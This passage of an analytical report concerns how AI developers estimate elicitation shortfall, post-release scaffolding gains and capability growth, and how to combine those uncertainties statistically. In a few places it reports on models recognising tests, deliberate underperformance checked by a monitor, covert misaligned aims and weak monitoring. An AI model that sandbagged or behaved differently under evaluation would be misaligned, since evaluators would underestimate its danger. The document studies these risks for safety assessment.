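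To avoid the trap, Yang and Shi measured each model's strength on different tasks from the ones they used to measure its gain. They tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, where an agent must follow company policy while helping a simulated customer of an airline, shop or phone company. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model, in which one planned and talked to the customer, one handled the database and one advised on policy. In all, they ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

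The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that met the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of the 13, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on the team's computation, it at best matched the single agent while typically using 5.5 times as many tokens.

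Stronger models' scores often fell more when the models worked as a team. On the phone company's tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 91% to 11%. But a strong model's score also has further to fall, and the team ran out of tokens in 68% of those conversations. With strength measured on other tasks, the estimated slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68. Because this interval includes zero, it is unclear whether the team's disadvantage grows with the model's strength.

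The team also had a design flaw, in that its planner never saw the specifications of the database tools. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. A fix raised this share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment. The results are therefore good evidence that a team can make things worse at any level of ability, but a poor guide to how much a well-designed team could add at most.

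### When stronger models write the scaffolds

People wrote or commissioned most of the scaffolds described so far. Models can now write them too, which is another link between post-release enhancement and capability growth. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked various models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model whose weights stayed fixed. The test had 3,900 questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Each model writing a scaffold could practise on 195 questions with known answers and revise its scaffold any number of times.

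GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a scaffold, and the full-size GPT-5.4 scored 62%. GPT-5.4-mini improved in all 57 runs with a scaffold, averaging 76%, and reached 91% with the best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5.

Stronger models wrote much better scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini gained an average of 19 points with its own scaffolds and 39 points with those written by GPT-5.5. Scaffolds also improved when the model writing them reasoned for longer. The average score with Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds rose from 71% at its lowest reasoning setting to 86% at its highest.

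These results suggest that capability growth in new models can enhance models already released. Testers of an imaginary model, Alder, can ask it to write a scaffold for itself before release, so whatever that scaffold would add is elicitation shortfall. They can't ask Alder 2, which doesn't exist yet, but once it does, anyone with access can have it write a better scaffold for Alder. The extra gain is post-release enhancement. If the figures for GPT-5.4-mini were typical, about half the total gain would depend on having the stronger model write the scaffold.

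The builder can come from a different developer than the model it improves. In one of the coding environments that Qian and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 84%. Progress at any leading company could therefore raise the capability of many older models at about the same time. This would link enhancement to the general pace of capability growth, but the older models in the fastest-growing family would not necessarily gain the most.

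Fine-tuning, like scaffolding, can improve a model after release. One enhancement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed was fine-tuning a small model on detailed explanations written by a larger one. They estimated that this improved the small model about as much as a tenfold increase in its training compute would have, and that it cost about 2.5% as much as the original training.

In the run where GPT-5.4-mini reached 91%, ordinary program code answered 86% of the questions without calling the model. On one of the four question sets, many answers depend only on whether a character saw an event, which a program can often work out. Across the runs that recorded how they produced each answer, scaffolds that gave more of the work to code tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. Part of the small model's apparent improvement comes from the builder's understanding of the test, which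 is written into the program.

That limits what we can infer about danger from the result. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer system doesn't reduce to fixed rules as easily, and a builder may not have 195 solved examples to practise on. An attacker with access to the stronger model could also use it directly. Using it to improve an older model matters more if the stronger model refuses the dangerous task but will help with harmless-looking scaffolds, or if the older model has published weights and nobody can monitor its use.

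Qian and colleagues also had five of the builders write scaffolds for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It gained 11 points, from 76% to 87%, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points with the same builders. The scaffolds never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on any question set, but they lowered Gemini's in 9 of 20 cases, mostly on questions it already answered well. These results support the repair account.

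### More tokens and partial solutions

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, which allows a fairly clean comparison of how model size affects the gain from longer reasoning. The larger model took nine times as much computation to train. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla compared the two models' scores at low, medium and high reasoning settings on a range of benchmarks. The larger model always scored higher, but which model gained more from extra reasoning varied by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's, while on τ²-bench the smaller model gained more per token.

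The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, which Ruiloba Portilla ranked with a difficulty index from Epoch AI. A plausible reason is that the smaller model can use extra reasoning to complete an easy task but not a hard one. With two models and three settings each, the evidence is suggestive at best. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend toward larger gains per token in newer models, and on a set of competition mathematics problems the gain per token had fallen steadily. This suggests that strength by itself does not raise the gain from each token.

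A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one's score by using more tokens. On a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those with ten times as much training needed about 111,000. But the groups with more training levelled off at higher scores.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct kind of help. They ran AI agents on tasks in eight scientific fields and gave some agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt. One or two good steps were enough to improve results on tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as fitting a model to predict a material's properties. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown substance, agents improved only when they received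 nearly the whole solution.

This is close to what the leverage account would predict, since an agent can use a hint only if it can do most of what remains. In over 25,000 runs, the model's reasoning ability also accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, and the choice of scaffold for just 1.5%. But Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two fairly similar scaffolds, one of them ReAct, so a very different scaffold might have made more difference.

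### Can difficulty and headroom reconcile the results?

The leverage account seems to fit hard tasks better, and the repair account easy ones. One explanation is that neither account describes a real difference between models. If a model fails almost every task, an improvement is unlikely to let it solve many more, and a model that already solves almost every task has few left to gain.

Suppose that an enhancement triples every model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and that a strong model's odds are nine times a weak model's on every task.

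| Model and tasks | Score before | Score after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, easy tasks | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| Strong model, easy tasks | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| Weak model, hard tasks | 5% | 14% | 9 |
| Strong model, hard tasks | 32% | 59% | 27 |

The weak model's success rate rises more on the easy tasks and the strong model's rises more on the hard ones, even though the enhancement triples the odds of success for both. On the time-horizon scale, the two models would gain equally if halving the length of a task doubled the odds of success. Tripling the odds would then triple the horizon, so every model would gain log₂(3), or about 1.6 doublings, regardless of its strength.

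Several results fit the idea that gains depend on how much room a model has to improve. On one of Qian and colleagues' question sets, both models started at around 50%, and GPT-5.4-mini gained 39 points while the generally stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 42. Over all four sets, the scaffolds removed 51% of the weaker model's failures and 46% of the stronger one's, which are much closer than the raw gains of 26 and 11 points. Ruiloba Portilla's finding that the larger model gains more on harder benchmarks also fits, as do the shrinking gains from repeated short attempts on benchmarks where newer models already score highly.

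Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between headroom and gain, but this is weaker support than it looks. If a scaffold's code raised every model's score to 90%, each gain would equal 90 minus the starting score, so gain would correlate perfectly with headroom even though the models had contributed nothing.

Starace's results fit less well. On the easier questions, Haiku had the most headroom of the five models, with a starting score of 46%, yet no scaffold added more than 2 points. On the harder questions, the best scaffold multiplied the odds of success by 2.2 for Haiku, 2.7 for Sonnet, 4.1 for Opus, 2.7 for Gemini and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. These figures come from small samples and mix scaffolds with tools, but they should be roughly equal if the enhancement had the same effect on every model. The differences suggest that the gain also depends on how well a technique suits a particular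 model. GPT-5.5 had the smallest increase and Opus the largest, although both are flagship models.

Headroom also cannot explain the cases where an enhancement lowered performance. Yang and Shi's team of agents made both weak and strong models perform worse, and the plan-first scaffold halved Haiku's score on questions where Haiku had plenty of room to improve.

Difficulty and headroom therefore explain much of the disagreement over percentage scores, and once they are accounted for, there is no clear relation between a model's strength and how much it really gains. A strong model that gains little on a nearly solved test may still gain a lot on the harder tasks near a danger threshold. The better reason to expect enhancement and growth to rise together is that new frontier models can write scaffolds for old ones. That effect depends on how strong the new models become, and may depend little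 on the strength of the old ones.

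## Shared causes of error in the three estimates

A developer can underestimate all three quantities at once even if they are unrelated. It usually estimates them with the same tasks, staff and scaffold, so a fault in any of these can make all three estimates too low.

### How a widening shortfall hides growth

As before, let *C* be a model's best possible horizon and *S* its elicitation shortfall, both in doublings, so that a test measures M = C − S. For an old model (1) and its successor (2), measured growth is therefore

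M₂ − M₁ = (C₂ − C₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

which is true growth minus the growth of the shortfall. If testers miss two doublings in both models, the errors cancel. If they miss one in the old model and two in the new one, measured growth is one doubling too low. A developer who relies on it will choose a smaller growth allowance, although its models are improving as fast as ever. The shortfall may have widened because the new model is more capable, or just because the testers were busier.

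Token caps give an idea of the size of this error. With the small cap, AISI's February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. The 60% faster growth with the larger cap would shorten it to 4.7/1.6, or about 2.94 months. Over six months, the horizon would then grow by a factor of

- 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 with the small cap
- 2^(6/2.94) ≈ 4.1 with the large cap.

This is only an illustration, because the two published figures cover different periods. The 4.7-month figure applies to models since late 2024, and the 60% figure to models from a single later year.

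The difference is about 0.8 doublings. Suppose the developer also takes its shortfall allowance from tests of the previous model, six months earlier. The shortfall has widened since then, so that allowance is also 0.8 doublings too small. The same token cap causes both errors, which together leave the total about 1.5 doublings too low, a factor of almost three.

A token cap can also make the estimate of post-release enhancement too low. If a new scaffold adds two doublings to a released model but needs more tokens than the cap allows, a retest might show only one. The developer would then expect too little from the next scaffold.

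Chance error in a single test can also affect two estimates. A developer that expects the next release to gain as much as the last one did will forecast M₂ + (M₂ − M₁). If M₂ is half a doubling too low by chance, the starting level and the growth are each too low by that amount, and the forecast is too low by a full doubling. When the errors in M₁ and M₂ are independent and equally large on average, the errors in level and growth have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71. Fitting a trend through many releases weakens this correlation, but it doesn't correct for a shortfall that widens throughout.

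### Too few hard tasks

If a test cannot measure time horizons above 16 hours and a model already reaches 16, better elicitation, a new scaffold and a stronger successor will all seem to add nothing. In practice, the fitted curve can extend beyond the longest tasks, so the estimates usually become noisy before they stop rising.

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, even though METR had recently enlarged its task set and raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. If that figure were exact, the growth between the two models could be anything from 0.1 to 3.7 doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the set has few very long tasks and that the human times for these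 are more often guesses. In January, Cotra had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, already above the long-run trend, but by March this seemed much too low.

The method of analysis also matters more when there are so few hard tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The mistake had therefore inflated METR's estimate of growth.

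An error in the recorded human times could make growth look slower than it is. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short, which would make the newest models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changed doubling times.

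Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who measured growth over the easier range and projected the same rate over the harder one would overestimate future growth.

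In November 2026, METR reported results on new and much harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Longer tasks extend the range the scale can measure, but models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with those people is less useful for tracking further progress.

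METR also added open-ended tasks, whose answers a program cannot simply check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Human judgement is slower and more expensive than automatic scoring, so it is harder to repeat such a test with several scaffolds, larger budgets and older models. A developer would need those repetitions to estimate the three allowances.

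### One team and one scaffold

For each new model, METR first tries scaffolds on a small set of development tasks. It picks a suitable one and fixes spurious failures before running the larger test. This is a sensible way to avoid tuning the scaffold to the test, but all later results depend on which scaffold METR picks.

Suppose a team uses ReAct, a simple loop, for both an old model and a new one. The old model works well in it, but the new one would gain a doubling in a different scaffold. The team therefore underestimates both the new model's capability and the growth between the two models by one doubling. If the team later looks for post-release gains, it will probably start with the methods it knows and may miss that doubling again. This is a realistic risk, since METR saw Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 do better in different scaffolds.

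### Less time for each model

METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Staff have to arrange access, choose a scaffold, restart failed runs, and check whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens. Between 4 February and 8 May 2026, METR added six new models to its public list, about one every two weeks. It still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and warned readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. If the strongest models are missing, the trend in the list will be too flat.

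Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A month of elicitation work, as in METR's example protocol, would have taken up two fifths of that interval. If testers spend a month on the old model and two weeks on the new one, they may leave a shortfall of half a doubling in the old model and a full doubling in the new one, which would make measured growth half a doubling too low. The testers also have less time to learn how the new model responds to better tools, so they know less about what users might later achieve.

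Longer tests have a drawback too. If horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, the best models improve by about a third of a doubling during a month of testing. Frequent releases can even help with the growth allowance, because the developer has to forecast only the few months until it can measure the next model.

Release intervals might also create a real link between growth and shortfall. If the developers whose models improve fastest also release them most often, they will have the least time to test each one. METR's dates are too few to establish whether this happens.

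### Relying on the developer's account

Outside evaluators often need information that only the developer has. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But if OpenAI's staff had overlooked a problem, their answers could have led METR to make the same mistake. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, which gave METR evidence beyond OpenAI's answers.

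The problem is greater when outsiders review a developer's conclusions without testing the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic says this claim could be wrong if the capabilities are stronger than it believes, if they change suddenly with scale, or if models recognise tests more often than it thinks. Recognising tests could add to the elicitation shortfall, while a sudden change with scale would make growth faster than earlier releases suggest.

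Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their agreement therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's capability estimates, and reviewers who have only the report can't discover an elicitation failure that Anthropic missed. However, examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring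 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI takes over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this conclusion on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizons would have roughly doubled in that time.

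Outsiders may also underestimate growth because they don't see a developer's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still read the results of Anthropic's public models as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Once he includes the internal models, progress looks about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

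Readers can check only part of the case for that estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute.

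### Outdated tests in published research

A regulator without its own laboratory may turn to academic papers to learn how much testers usually miss and how fast models improve. Many of these papers test models that were already behind the best ones. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, it uses a capability index from Epoch AI to compare the tested models with the strongest public model at the time of the test.

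The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it widened by 4.07 points a year. The formula for measured growth applies here too, with the gap in place of the shortfall, so an estimate of yearly progress based on the models in these papers would be about four points too low.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts state when the researchers ran their tests, and the audit estimated many of the other dates. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may use newer models, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the other papers look more outdated than they were.

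Old results can also bias the shortfall estimate. Models from before November 2025 gained little from extra tokens on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, so papers about them would suggest that a small token budget is harmless. Missing details make this bias hard to correct. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

The same paper may also have several weaknesses. A research group with little money might choose a cheap model, give it no tools and keep its reasoning short. *Frontier Lag* suggests that shared limits on cost and access could produce this pattern, but did not test this. In its simple calculation, if nine aspects of a test each retain 95% of a model's capability and the losses are independent, the test shows 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. In practice, one aspect can partly make up for another. *Frontier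 Lag* also didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so it can't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change.

### How much independent testing helps

Different teams with their own tasks and scaffolds are less likely to make the same mistake, and some of their results agree well. AISI compared its 4.7-month doubling time for cybersecurity with METR's results on software tasks, which implied 4.2 months at the same 80% success rate. Over six months, these rates give growth of 2.4 and 2.7 times. AISI's result also didn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three separate metrics, so a fault in one set of tasks is less likely to explain the acceleration.

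But two teams can agree because they share a bias. In the illustration above, raising the token budget would shorten AISI's estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, a much larger change than the difference between AISI's and METR's estimates. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so its estimate should be less exposed to this error.

The tasks also overlap in subject, despite their separate origins. Epoch AI's three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Progress may have been slower in other fields.

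Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks of this kind greatly overstate what models can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Both gaps exceed five doublings, and OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. An allowance based on checkable tasks could therefore be too large for a danger that involves messy, long-running projects, yet too small for one such as breaking into a computer, where an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked.

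Some critics doubt that the outside testers are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Before its November finding about the warning threshold, it reviewed the February 2026 edition in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

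Those disagreements are evidence of independent judgement, but correcting a shared measurement error also requires independent data. A reviewer who disagrees with Anthropic about what a score means is still using the same score, so any error in it affects both conclusions. A team that runs its own tasks, with its own scaffold and enough tokens, might find the error.

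## How dependence changes the total allowance

Correlation changes how far the total is likely to be from its expected value, but not the expected value itself. A developer that expects an elicitation shortfall of 1 doubling, a post-release enhancement of 0.5 and capability growth of 1.2 should expect a total of 2.7 doublings, whether or not the three tend to be high in the same models. Correlation still affects a cautious allowance, which has to cover most of the cases in which the total is higher than 2.7.

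The four imaginary models from the explanation of correlation had shortfalls of 0, 1, 2 and 3 doublings and enhancements of 2, 1, 3 and 6, so their totals are 2, 2, 5 and 9. Suppose instead that the model with the smallest shortfall had the largest enhancement, the model with the next smallest shortfall had the next largest enhancement, and so on. The totals would then be 6, 4, 4 and 4. The average total is 4.5 either way, but the allowance needed to cover all four models falls from 9 doublings to 6.

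The average is unaffected by the pairing only when gains are measured in doublings, which add up, and not when they are measured in hours. The first set of totals multiplies the four time horizons by 138 on average and the second by only 28, because the first includes a model with nine doublings, which multiply its time horizon by 512.

### Straight sums and root-sum-squares

The usual formula for combining uncertainties comes from the science of measurement. JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international standards bodies, sets it out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. For a sum of three quantities, it is

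s² = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + 2 × (r₁₂s₁s₂ + r₁₃s₁s₃ + r₂₃s₂s₃)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the total, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are those of shortfall, enhancement and growth, and r₁₂ is the correlation between shortfall and enhancement (likewise for the other pairs). The square of a standard deviation is a *variance*, and each product in the brackets is a covariance.

If every correlation is 1, the right-hand side equals (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)², so the standard deviations add to give the *straight sum*. If every correlation is 0, the bracketed terms are zero and the result is the *root-sum-square*, the square root of s₁² + s₂² + s₃². This is smaller than the straight sum because a high value of one quantity is often offset by a low value of another. Correlations between 0 and 1 give results in between, and negative correlations can take the result below the root-sum-square.

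JCGM illustrates the difference with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, connected in series. A laboratory has calibrated all ten against the same reference resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. If the reference is slightly off, all ten calibrations are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the whole chain is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. The root-sum-square would be 0.32 ohm, less than a third of the correct value. A developer that estimates all three allowances with the same token cap and scaffold has a similar problem, because the estimates share any error that the cap or scaffold introduces.

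In the resistor example, the correlation is between estimates, since the resistors have fixed values. AI developers are uncertain both because their estimates contain errors and because there are real differences between models. Both sources of uncertainty contribute to the covariance, so the correct correlation to use could be well above zero even if the true quantities were unrelated.

### A worked total

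The next example uses the expected amounts from the start of this section. The spread is the distance from the expected amount to the 95% value, which the quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding. All the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Expected amount | Spread | Separate 95% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Post-release enhancement | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Capability growth | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
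| Straight sum | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

The spread can realistically be nearly as large as the expected amount. McFadyen and colleagues found average gains of about 12 points from larger token budgets on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with reported spreads of 11.0 and 10.4 points. An allowance equal to the average gain would have been too small for some of their models.

Suppose the three quantities are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Each spread is then 1.645 standard deviations, and because the multiple is the same for all three, the formula also works with spreads in place of standard deviations. If all three pairs have the same correlation *r*, the spread of the total is

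√(0.8² + 0.6² + 1.0² + 2r × (0.48 + 0.80 + 0.60)) = √(2 + 3.76r)

| Correlation in every pair | Spread of the total | Total allowance (doublings) | Factor | Two-hour model counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 5.1 | 34 | 69 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 4.7 | 25 | 51 hours |
| 0 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 17 | 35 hours |
| −0.3 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 12 | 25 hours |

A model like Alder, whose danger threshold is 4.3 doublings above its measured horizon, stays below that threshold if the three quantities are independent, but a correlation of 0.17 between every pair is enough to put it above. Most AI studies have samples too small to distinguish a correlation that size from zero.

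The table stops at −0.3 because three quantities cannot all have strong negative correlations with one another. If high shortfall goes with low enhancement, and low enhancement with high growth, then shortfall and growth tend to be high together. The lowest correlation that all three pairs can share is −0.5.

A developer that assumes the wrong correlation will set its allowance too low or too high. If it assumes independence and allows 4.1 doublings, it intends for 5% of models to exceed the allowance, but about 12% will if the true correlation is 0.5, and about 17% will if it is 1. If it instead uses the straight sum of 5.1 doublings when the quantities are independent, only about one model in 400 will exceed the allowance, so the developer will sometimes delay or restrict models that it could safely have released.

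The same correlation changes the total more for some pairs than for others, because each covariance depends on the size of both spreads. If shortfall and growth have a correlation of 0.5 and the other pairs have none, the total is 4.37 doublings, just over Alder's threshold. If only enhancement and growth have that correlation, the total is 4.31, and if only shortfall and enhancement do, it is 4.27. Both are just under the threshold. In this example, research on the correlation between shortfall and growth would be the most useful.

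Once the developer learns the value of one quantity, correlation does change what to expect of the others. Suppose a late round of elicitation shows that the shortfall was 1.8 doublings, its 95% value. If the quantities are independent, the expected total rises to 1.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 3.5 doublings. With correlations of 0.5, the developer should also raise its expected enhancement from 0.5 to 0.8 and its expected growth from 1.2 to 1.7, for a total of 4.3. The developer should add these further 0.8 doublings as long as the correlation reflects real differences between models and not just how hard the testers tried.

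### When separate 95% allowances are not enough

Adding the separate 95% allowances corresponds to a correlation of 1, and is the most cautious choice when the quantities are jointly normal. The same holds for the wider family of *elliptical* distributions, which share the normal distribution's symmetry. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) describes ordinary correlation as a natural measure of dependence for this family. For other distributions, the sum can be too small.

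Suppose that two kinds of gain, such as a trick that testers missed and an invention made after release, are each worth 3 doublings with probability 0.04 and zero otherwise. The 95% value of each gain is zero, so adding these values gives an allowance of zero. But if the two gains never occur in the same model, 8% of models will gain 3 doublings and exceed that allowance.

| How the two gains occur | Chance of 3 doublings | Chance of 6 doublings | 95% value of the total | 97% value of the total |
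|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 8% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Independently | 7.7% | 0.2% | 3 | 3 |
| Always together | 0% | 4% | 0 | 6 |

The expected total is 0.24 doublings in every row. Perfect correlation gives the smallest allowance at the 95% level, because the gains are then concentrated in 4% of models, which lie above the 95th percentile. At the 97% level, it gives the largest allowance. When gains never coincide, their correlation is only −0.04, which few studies could distinguish from zero.

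Banks have the same difficulty. They call a figure like the 95% value *value at risk*, and *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014), a paper on banking rules, warns that the value at risk for combined holdings can exceed the sum of the separate values. Value at risk also doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of cases are. For these reasons, banking regulators proposed replacing it with the average of the worst cases, which finance calls *expected shortfall*. That average is called the *tail average* here to avoid confusion with elicitation shortfall, which is unrelated.

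The tail average of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate tail averages, so adding them never understates it. For each rare gain, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with a gain of 3 doublings and 1% with none, so the tail average is 2.4 and the sum for the two gains is 4.8. The tail average of the total is also 4.8 if the gains always occur together, but 3 if they never do. An allowance of 4.8 doublings would still be too small for a model with both gains, which total 6, but the developer would have noticed that large gains were possible.

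A tail average depends on the rarest cases, which are the hardest to estimate. A developer that has assessed 20 models has, on average, one observation in the worst 5% of cases.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

A developer that can describe each quantity separately but knows nothing about how they are related can still calculate the highest and lowest totals that any relation would allow. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews such methods for engineers. Its simplest case concerns two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If the events are independent, both happen with probability 0.064. Without that assumption, the probability of both could be anything from 0, if one event rules out the other, to 0.22, if the less likely event happens only when the other does.

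Kolmogorov asked what bounds apply to a sum when only the separate distributions are known, and Makarov found them for two quantities. With more than two, the exact bounds are often hard to calculate, but the sum of the tail averages is a simple upper limit on the 95% value of the total.

In the worked example, suppose that each of the three quantities is still normal by itself, but that their dependence could take any form. The tail average of a normal quantity is 2.06 standard deviations above its expected value, compared with 1.645 for the 95% value. The upper limit is therefore

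2.7 + 2.4 × (2.06/1.645) ≈ 5.7 doublings

A similar calculation with the averages of the lower 95% of cases gives a lower limit of about 2.5. The right allowance is somewhere between these limits, which correspond to factors of about 6 and 52. For a model with a measured horizon of two hours, the adjusted horizon would be between 12 and 104 hours. With an interval this wide, evaluators can clear a model that is very far from the threshold, but they can't settle a case like Alder's.

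The total can exceed the straight sum of 5.1, even though that sum already assumes perfect correlation. Under perfect correlation, the worst 5% of models include some with extremely high totals and others with totals barely above 5.1. If instead the most extreme shortfalls occur with growth that is high but not extreme, and the most extreme growth occurs with shortfalls that are high but not extreme, every total in that group is well above 5.1. How the quantities are related in the other 95% of models makes no difference.

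A low overall correlation offers less protection than it seems to. According to *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, the worst case may be possible even when the quantities are uncorrelated or only mildly correlated, although a limit on the variance of the total can sometimes narrow the bounds. *A duality approach to the worst case value at risk* (2009) derives bounds for two quantities whose covariance is known. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default, and correlations below 0.1. The worst-case loss at the 99.9% level was 50 times what a bank would calculate if it had not yet experienced a once-in-a-thousand-years event.

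The bounds widen when extreme values are more common. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* calculates them for eight identical losses with a heavy-tailed distribution, like those banks see from fraud and system failures. At the 99.9% level, the separate values add up to 245, but the true value for the total could be anywhere from 31 to 465. Banks often treat the straight sum as an upper limit and then subtract 10 to 30% for diversification, which would leave them with 170 to 220, less than half the worst case.

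AI gains measured in doublings are probably less extreme than that. A normal distribution in doublings already allows for some very large gains in hours, so gains that extreme would require heavy tails even after taking logarithms. But nobody has measured enough models to check. If breakthroughs like the rare gains above were common, the worked example would understate the risk.

Sometimes a developer can avoid the question of dependence. Ferson and colleagues point out that dependence usually doesn't matter when an analyst knows only the range of one of the two quantities. Suppose that growth has a 95% value of 2.2 doublings and that enhancement is certain to be between 0 and 1.5. The total then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 3.7, whatever the relation between them. But it is hard to find a range that is certain. A limit on how many tokens users can buy might provide one for enhancement,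 but that limit wouldn't hold if somebody stole the model's weights.

### Correlation and interaction

Correlation describes which values tend to occur together, while *interaction* means that one gain changes the size of another. Either can exist without the other. Suppose a new scaffold adds 1 doubling to every existing model's horizon and 1.5 to every successor's. Growth has then increased the gain from the scaffold, even if the models with the largest growth don't otherwise tend to have large enhancements.

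The simplest way to include an interaction is to add a product term to the sum. With *S* for shortfall, *E* for enhancement and *G* for growth, the total becomes

S + E + G + k × E × G

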